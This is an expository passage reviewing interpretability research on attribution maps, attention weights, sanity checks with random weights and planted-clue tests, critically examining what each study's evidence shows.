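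In a subset of 57 cases that excluded agent tasks, the map gave a clue in 34. The case counts in the annotators' agreement checks roughly indicate how often either the map or the graph helped: 18 of 21 cases for instructions, 24 of 34 for coding and 5 of 16 for mathematics.

Whether something counts as a clue is partly a matter of opinion. At first, the annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of another set of coding cases.

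The most common pattern was a relevant word with too little influence. One prompt was for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, though " and" would have been acceptable. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction didn't count against the comma, but in the larger Qwen3-4B's map it clearly did. The researchers conclude that the small model underweighted the instruction.

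But elsewhere, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* praises AttnLRP for giving high importance to "commas" in this same case. Both descriptions could be true if the word had a positive score, which would mean that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. That would be a different fault from ignoring the instruction. Deleting the instruction would help distinguish the two, because the comma should become less likely if the mention had encouraged it, while little should change if the model had ignored the instruction.

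Another example shows that whether a map counts as containing a clue depends on the annotators' judgment. Asked to repeat a request word for word and then answer it, Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of starting its answer with an opening bracket. The map gave "First" a large positive score and the bracket a substantial negative one. The researchers counted this as a map without a clue and used the graph to describe how the two competed from layer to layer. But the map already suggests a simple explanation, that the model kept copying after it should have stopped. Changing "First" to "Now" in the prompt would test this, because a model that was still copying should write "Now".

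The researchers also used larger models to map the instruction failures of Qwen3-0.6B. Where a larger model preferred the right token, the scores of the instruction, the task and the answer so far all became negative on average. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But much of the shift is to be expected whatever the reasons, because the scores roughly add up to Δ, which is negative whenever the model prefers the right token. The change in the instruction's score is more informative, since the total could have become negative even if that score had stayed the same.

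A map can also highlight the relevant inputs when the answer is wrong, so checking for misplaced highlights won't catch every mistake. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. To answer each question, the models had to chain together two to five facts from the prompt. When they answered incorrectly, the scores stayed on the relevant facts and didn't move to the distractors.

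### Using a map to choose what to test

The strongest argument for these maps is that they save work. An average agent transcript in the study has 12,374 tokens, so testing each one separately would take 12,374 runs of the model. AttnLRP ranks all the tokens after one run and one backward pass, and an experimenter can then test the few at the top. A map that is often wrong can still be useful for choosing what to test, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that a token didn't matter.

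In one of the coding failures, the task was to write a function that takes two integers, a and b, and returns the even digits between them. One example in the prompt gives the larger number first, so the program has to start from the smaller number, with "range(min". Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a" instead. The attribution map gave a high positive score to "(a" in the function's first line, where the arguments appear, and the same token had much less influence in Qwen3-8B. The small model may therefore have copied "(a" from the first line regardless of which number was smaller, which would be hard to guess from the faulty program alone.

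The study's own check is inconclusive. In all 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens (1.7 on average) was enough to make the model rank another token above the original wrong one. But the new token could also be wrong, and the researchers didn't compare these results with those from masking random tokens.

A more specific test would be to swap the arguments in the first line to "(b, a)" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. A model that copies the first argument should now write "range(b". This would show where "(a" came from, but not why the model chose it over "(min". To find out, an experimenter could block attention to the first line at the step where the model chooses what follows "range". If the model then wrote "(min", copying had probably overridden a solution it had already computed. If it wrote another wrong token, it may never have detected that a could be larger than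 b, and preventing the copying wouldn't fix the program.

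## Attention weights and what the model uses

Blocking a model's attention to one line of a prompt is an intervention, because it changes the computation and may change the answer. Most attention maps only show the weights from one ordinary run. A word can get a large share of the attention in that run and still have little effect on the answer.

One reason is that the weight is only half of what a position contributes. The model also computes a list of numbers for each position j, called its value vⱼ, and an attention head at position i passes on the weighted sum

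outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a comma and 10% to "France". At full weight, the comma's value vector would raise the logit of "Paris" by 0.1 and the one at "France" would raise it by 6, so the comma adds 0.09 and "France" adds 0.6. The attention map makes the comma look nine times as important, although it contributes less than a sixth as much. If two positions have the same value vector, the head can move all its attention from one to the other without changing its output.

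At the start of the network, each position represents only its own word. Each layer then mixes in information from other positions, so a model that attends to a full stop could be using information about a name several words earlier. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing but still leaves out the value vectors.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when the text contains nothing useful to that head. In most trained transformers, the spare attention goes to an attention sink, usually the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. If attention were spread equally across a 1,000-token prompt, each token would receive 0.1%.

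Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut the average to 4.8%, which supports the idea that the sink absorbs attention a head doesn't need. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first position receives no information from later tokens, so its internal values are the same for every prompt that begins with the same token. Other researchers' theory that sinks store information for later use therefore can't explain a sink on the first token.

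Erasing tokens to measure their effect doesn't necessarily correct an attention map. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which dropping the first few tokens from a model's memory ruined its predictions, and keeping just four of them prevented this. Without those tokens to absorb it, spare attention presumably lands on words whose values do affect the output. An attention map and an erasure map could therefore both assign high importance to the first token, even though it contains no information about the question.

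### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention maps concerned an older kind of model built on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the summaries at all the words. Researchers often presented these weights as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in two ways.

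They first ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by erasure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ for some of their tasks, listed separately for each class in tasks with two classes.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and erasure, LSTM | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
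|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model without an LSTM, where each position holds information only about its own word. Its correlations are much higher, as one would expect if mixing information between positions is part of the problem.

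Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Gradients and erasure agreed with each other better than either did with attention, but both have faults, and Jain and Wallace call them insufficient for interpreting a model. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients missed any effect that a word has by changing those weights. Erasure includes that effect and gave similar results.

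In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. One film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model rated the review 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale, with much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found a set that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

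Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not this argument. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, and Jain and Wallace replaced those weights with ones the model would never produce. Long film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Finding another possible explanation also doesn't make the original one false. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) likewise calls it unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same prediction.

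*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which John and Sandra each travel to the garden, in separate sentences, and the model's attention is on the "garden" in Sandra's sentence. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that when attention is altered on such tasks, it tends to fall on another copy of the right word. Both copies support the same answer, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of which copy the model had used. Changing Sandra's "garden" to "kitchen" and letting the model compute its own attention would show which one it relied on.

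In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention with equal weights to see whether the models needed it. They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a small network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights carried useful information. The scores are F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

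| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Small network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Small network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Small network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
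| Small network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Giving every word equal weight barely lowered the LSTM's score on the short reviews. On two news datasets, including the hockey and baseball posts, the score fell by less than 0.01. Attention had its lowest correlations with gradients and erasure on those posts, so the most striking row of Jain and Wallace's results comes from a task where learned attention hardly helps.

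The adversary in the last row is a complete LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the models' attention differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's weights did. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks.

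Wiegreffe and Pinter take the adversary's poor scores in the small network as a sign that its weights are a worse explanation. But its scores are just as good on the anaemia task, and poor scores on other tasks don't show that the explanation is worse. The adversary's summary at "was" may contain information about "waste", while the small network receives only "was". The adversary's attention could accurately reflect which positions the LSTM uses and still be useless to a network without those summaries.

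The success of the original weights is also limited evidence. It shows that they tend to fall on words that help with the task, so it is hard to call them arbitrary. But it doesn't show that they record what the LSTM did, because a person's highlighting might help the small network too, and that wouldn't be a record of the LSTM's computation.

Jain and Wallace's practical warning still holds. A high attention weight doesn't establish that a prediction depended on that word, and some models can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* even describes how to train models to produce misleading attention maps that people find believable. But Jain and Wallace's broader claim, that attention provides no meaningful explanation, needs more evidence than a set of weights the model never computed.

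### Raising attention to function words

Changing a transformer's attention weights and letting the change affect the later layers avoids part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Attention bias optimization did this in the password test with a separate bias for each token. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added the same bias to all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head. They were testing whether these tokens relay information forward through a text.

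With a bias of 2, attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a modest shift for a bias of this size. The bias did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances and lost up to 1.5 over longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points with a bias of only 0.1.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter through the information stored at their positions, not through the attention they receive. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, the texts were at most 512 tokens long, and both LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Applying the same bias to all heads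 could also help some and disrupt others. They present the experiment as a test of retrieval, but they ran it on Wikipedia text and don't clearly define the score they measured.

They did run a separate retrieval test, without any bias, in which the model had to rank the right name above three others. From it they conclude that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict retrieval. Their own figures suggest otherwise:

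| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |

Of the three models, the one that kept the most attention on distant inputs did best. The models also differ in size and training, so this result doesn't show that attention was the cause, but it isn't evidence against that explanation.

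Whether extra attention to a position changes the output depends on what the position holds. Raising attention did change the answer in the test with contradictory passwords, where the message contained a competing answer, but most function words contain nothing that favours one answer over another.

### Looking at the right part of a picture

Models that answer questions about pictures divide each picture into patches and process them much like words. An attention map over the patches is easy to check by eye, and a bright spot on the right object makes an answer look trustworthy.

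Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention maps with boxes that people had drawn around the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attended mainly to the question, while roughly layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the boxes. Across several model families, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model attended to the right place but answered "nano receiver", probably because those words often appear near the brand name "Logitech" in its training data.

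The paper's title suggests that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. Attention to a region doesn't establish that they perceived it, because a model can attend to a label and still misread it. When Liu and colleagues used the deep-layer attention to highlight the region in the picture and ran the model again, accuracy consistently improved, so the maps did locate something useful. But the highlighted picture is a new input, and the model may have read the label correctly only the second time.

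In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sharply focused map makes a correct answer more likely. They measured how widely attention was spread and how many separate spots it formed on 3,090 questions. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, respectively, with 95% intervals within 0.05 of zero. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single compact spot, but the model answered that a dog was not wearing a collar when it was.

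These measures ignore where the spot is, so a sharp focus on the wrong object counts as sharp. The study therefore rules out sharpness as a sign of a correct answer, but leaves open whether attention to the right region is one. Given one correct and one wrong answer, a classifier trained on the attention of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 would rate the correct one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the model's internal values at a single layer reached 95.6%. Any information attention carries about correctness is apparently spread over many layers, so a person looking at a heat map wouldn't see it.

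Attention can still be necessary for the answer. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The main text gives no comparison with masking a random 30%, so part of the drop may come from masking that much of the image, regardless of which patches are chosen.

### Heads that matter only for some questions

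Whether a head's attention matters can depend on the question. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models strange pictures paired with unfinished sentences, such as a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with the text "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%.

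The 20 heads that most strongly favoured the word matching the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the picture at the last position of the prompt, compared with 22% for the average head. Another 20 heads favoured the word from common knowledge. Weakening the first group's attention to the picture and strengthening the second group's attention to the text raised the share of common-knowledge answers from 27% to 74%. Doing the same to 100 random heads had little effect.

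As a control, Ortu and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary questions about whether an object is in a picture:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Picture attention removed in the 20 heads | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 87% | 87% | 50% |

The answers depended on the picture, but not on these heads' attention to it. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the heads affect the answer when the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. Redundancy could also explain the result. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 heads, and the experiment blocked 20 of them at one position, so others may have supplied the same information, as with the redundant inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂).

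The control was also milder than the main experiment. It set the attention to the picture to zero. The strongest setting in the main experiment multiplied that attention by −2, which gives negative weights that a normal run can't produce, and multiplied the other group's attention to the text by 4. Using the same settings on both sets of questions would make the comparison fairer.

For the strange pictures, the attention of the selected heads made a good map. Across 20 pictures in Gemma3, these heads gave patches on the odd object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background. The ratio was 0.9 for random heads, and the equivalent ratio for gradients was 1.7. In LLaVA-NeXT the selected heads had only a small advantage over gradients, with a ratio of 2.05 compared with 1.88. Deleting the patches these heads attended to in LLaVA-NeXT also restored common-knowledge answers more effectively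 than deleting the patches with the largest gradients. Ortu and colleagues chose the heads by their contribution to the output before looking at where they attended, whereas averaging over all heads includes them regardless of their contribution.

### A robot closing a jar

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention with an intervention score in a model that controls a simulated robot arm from three camera views and a written instruction. To compute the score, they blurred random parts of the picture, ran the model and recorded how far the predicted movement shifted. A region's score is the average squared shift over the runs in which that region was blurred. Computing the scores with 100 random masks took about 5 seconds, or 66 times as long as one normal prediction.

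When the task was to close a jar, attention was spread over the background, while the intervention score highlighted the gripper's fingers and the jar lid in the wrist camera's view. But the attention came from the part of the model that processes the picture before combining it with the instruction, so the same picture would give the same attention map if the instruction were to stack cups. The comparison therefore doesn't test attention in the layers that determine the movement.

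The intervention score can also be high for parts of the picture that the model doesn't use. By the paper's formulas, each part is blurred with a probability of 0.7. Suppose the movement shifts by 1 whenever the gripper is blurred and never depends on the wall. The gripper then scores 1. The wall scores 0.7, because the gripper is also blurred in 70% of the runs in which the wall is. The ranking is right, but a heat map of the raw scores would show the wall as fairly important. Subtracting the average shift in runs where the wall is visible, which is also 0.7, would bring the wall's score to zero.

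To validate the score, Zhang and colleagues altered the background in 1,000 recorded episodes and checked whether the map changed more when the predicted movement changed more. The correlations for three kinds of alteration were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the intervention score and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. A map can do well on this test by changing along with the predicted movement, even if it highlights the wrong place. The intervention score has an advantage because it is calculated from shifts in that movement. One of the three alterations also blurs random patches in the same way as the score does.

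A more independent check used the robot's success rate. The robot succeeded less often when more of the top-scoring 10% of the picture lay in the background, with a correlation of −0.77 over 41 tasks and five random seeds. The researchers tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Differences between the tasks could also produce this pattern even if the robot didn't rely on the background. For instance, small objects are harder to grasp and leave more background to fill the top 10%.

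A more direct test of the score would compare the background's share with how much the robot's movement changes when the background is altered. If the score is right, repainting the wall should change the movement most in the tasks where the wall scores highest. Zhang and colleagues had already measured such changes, but they don't report that comparison.

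## Image classifiers with random weights and with planted clues

The researchers in the robot study judged their maps partly by whether the maps changed when the predicted movement changed. An older test changes the model instead, by replacing its weights with random ones. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it, and a trained network stores what it has learned in them. With random weights, the network can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network has learned should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps of some popular methods hardly changed.

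### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

In the first test, the researchers randomized the weights, starting with the output layer and working down to the layer that receives the image, and made a new map after each step. They also randomized single layers and left the others intact.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a boot might carry the label "shirt", and then trains a new network. Large networks can memorise such labels. The researchers trained the networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although on new pictures the networks could only guess. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing how pictures relate to their correct labels.

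The tests covered a large network that classifies photographs and several small ones that classify handwritten digits or clothing. The methods tested included integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each record where some pattern occurs in the picture. It weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them up. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the results of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

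To compare two maps, the researchers ranked each map's pixels by score and correlated the rankings, once keeping the signs of the scores and once ignoring them. They also compared the directions of edges and used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch.

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
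| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Stays almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Keeps the object's shape, but the signs of the scores change |

The integrated gradients map of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the signed rankings of the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. In the label test, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit after the network had learned from shuffled labels.

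### How a random network can outline a bird

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply slopes by pixel brightness, so random slopes produce a noisy copy of the picture. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirms that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the model's parameters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also warn that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

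Even without the multiplication, a network with random weights can produce a map of edges. Suppose a network takes as input a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and its two randomly drawn weights are −3 and 2. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, one unit computes −3 × left + 2 × right and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network then adds up the outputs.

| Neighbouring pixels | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 5 |
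|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −1 | 7 | −5 |
| Output of the unit | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Only the unit at the step from dark to bright is active, so the gradient is −3 and 2 for the two pixels at that step and 0 for the other four. Adebayo and colleagues give a similar derivation for a one-layer network with 3-by-3 filters, and suggest that the principle may extend to deeper networks.

The gradient correctly describes the invented network, which responds only to small changes at the edge. But it would be wrong to conclude that training taught the network to respond to the edge. This mistake is easy to make with a photograph of a bird because people expect a bird classifier to respond to the bird's outline. Adebayo and colleagues show that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

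### Signs, tasks and noise

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit picture are black, and with a black baseline the method gives them a score of zero for every network. When the signs of the scores are ignored, these shared zeros push the rank correlation between any two maps towards 1. When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after they randomized the output layer. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the picture. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero.

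The scores had changed when the weights were randomized, but the maps hid this because they didn't show the scores' signs. Sundararajan and Taly say this shows that the original evidence against integrated gradients was faulty, not that the method is trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of tasks. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a map that marks it may be correct both for a trained network and for a random one that responds to any bright shape. They designed tasks for which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

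This example refutes the strongest claim in the 2018 paper, that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model. It is less helpful for an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the map may still look the same with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the maps by eye, the kind of evidence the 2018 paper warns against. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

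*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can also pass the randomization test for a bad reason. SSIM is close to zero for unrelated maps, so a method that output new random noise for every network would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

A faithful map, however, should keep some of its structure while only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of signals enter a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies only about a 3%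 chance that the weak group's total exceeds it.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The point about lower layers is weaker once every layer is random, and the maps from guided backpropagation still looked the same at that stage of the 2018 test.

### Random networks as a control group

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that many kinds of tools, including attribution maps and sparse autoencoders, produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the situations. The error came from running many statistical tests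 without correcting for their number.

The paper proposes using random networks as a control group. The experimenter chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, then computes it for the trained network and for B copies with new random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two of the copies match the trained network, the p-value is 3/21, or about 0.14. Other controls randomize one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, and each tests a different alternative explanation.

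The paper's own experiments use probes, which are small classifiers used to detect information in a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT identified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that every layer had learned something about sentiment.

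For attribution maps, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. But a good method can be accurate for random networks too. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, gradient times input gives the exact effect of setting each input to zero, whatever the weights are. T is then 1 for the trained model and every random copy, so p is also 1 and a perfect map fails the test.

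A better T would depend on what the model learned in training, such as the share of the score that falls on a region the trained model is known to use. The experimenter can know that region in advance by planting a clue there.

### A clue that an accurate model must use

In a simple example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network has learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On pictures with the square, the highest point was inside it for 96% of ordinary saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without the square, the highest point was where the square would have been for 56% of ordinary saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. A bright spot on an empty corner may be correct, because the absence of the square can be evidence that the picture shows something else.

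A planted clue settles what the map should show only if the model can't do without it. If a network could recognise cars equally well by their wheels, high accuracy wouldn't reveal whether it had used the square. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by making the original content of the pictures useless:

1. They take photographs of two similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern.
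2. They reassign each label by the equivalent of a coin flip, so the species no longer predicts the label.
3. In every picture that now has the positive label, they alter one region by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue.

A network that ignores the clue will get only half of the new pictures right on average. If the researchers instead keep each original label with probability r, the limit on its average accuracy is r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. A network that scores well above the limit must be using the clue.

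The grade for a map is

share = (total absolute score in the region) / (total absolute score in the picture).

The region counts in unaltered pictures too, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on new pictures. For these 70, the share of the score inside the region should be close to 1, but none of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of the score on regions that covered 40% of the picture, so a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside.

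The results also depended on the clue. SHAP worked best with watermarks, where its share rose as the network became more accurate during training and as the researchers enlarged the watermark. For most other combinations of method and clue, the share followed no clear trend. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map may be especially misleading about why a network gave a negative answer.

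The same paper tested attention in a text classifier. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, but in the first run the articles got 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

Zhou and colleagues' construction shows that the predicted class depends on the clue, but the bird could still affect the target score. Suppose the watermark raises the logit of the positive class by 10 and the shape of the beak changes it by up to 1. The beak would never change the predicted class, but a faithful map of the logit should still give it a little attribution. Replacing the bird while keeping the watermark would show how much of the attribution missing from the watermark is due to the bird's effect on the logit.

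### Rules that combine several objects

A watermark is a single region, but many decisions require a model to combine several. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested saliency methods on such decisions in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, using small black images that could contain a letter A or B, a large white box and a small white box. Simple rules depended on one object, such as the letter. Complex rules required both boxes, or used one object to determine which other object mattered. Under one complex rule, the large box decided the answer if the small box was present, and the letter decided it otherwise.

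The researchers trained a network on each rule and tested it on images that differed in only one object, to confirm that it had learned the rule. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its score fell on the relevant objects.

Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and several other methods did reasonably well on the simple rules, though their maps got worse as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image. Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only one variant of relevance propagation succeeded on every type of image for a complex rule, and only for the rule that required both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In one image, its maps showed the large box as most important even for a network that used only the letter.

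The plain gradient passed the randomization tests but did badly even on the simple rules, so a method can pass those tests and still produce wrong maps. Its low score may be partly due to the black background. The large box covers 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels, so its pixels must score about 40 times as much on average as the rest to get half of the total score. Methods that multiply by the input have an advantage because black pixels score zero. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of half in its worst cases, even on the simple rules.

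The background can't explain why maps often scored irrelevant objects higher than relevant ones. A map that marked both boxes and nothing else wouldn't show that the network depends on both. An experimenter would have to remove each box separately to find out, as with x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2.

### Marking a clue that the model ignores

Planting a clue can also show whether a map highlights a clue that the network doesn't rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag to all the training images of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in another age group. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it then moved more than 85% of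 these X-rays to the pre-puberty group, and used networks that moved fewer than 10% as controls. They ran similar tests on X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

The table shows the similarity, measured by SSIM, between the maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 count as moderate similarity in the paper, and values above 0.75 count as high.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
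|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag when the network relied on it. But they also marked the tag when the network ignored it, and for dogs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal in that case. When the clue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on it.

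Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined such false alarms in more detail in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The table shows how each group of networks scored on new pictures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

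| Watermark in training | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| On none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark, because its performance dropped when the watermark stopped being informative. The maps hardly reflected this difference between the groups. In all three groups, the watermarked area got about twice the average score per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's scores were highest in the maps for networks that had never seen it in training. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, while whether it had been a clue or a distraction in training explained only 2% to 3%.

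This result casts doubt on a well-known 2019 claim by other researchers that relevance propagation had exposed a classifier's shortcut by highlighting a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The classifier may well have used the watermark, but Clark and colleagues show that the map could have looked much the same if it hadn't.

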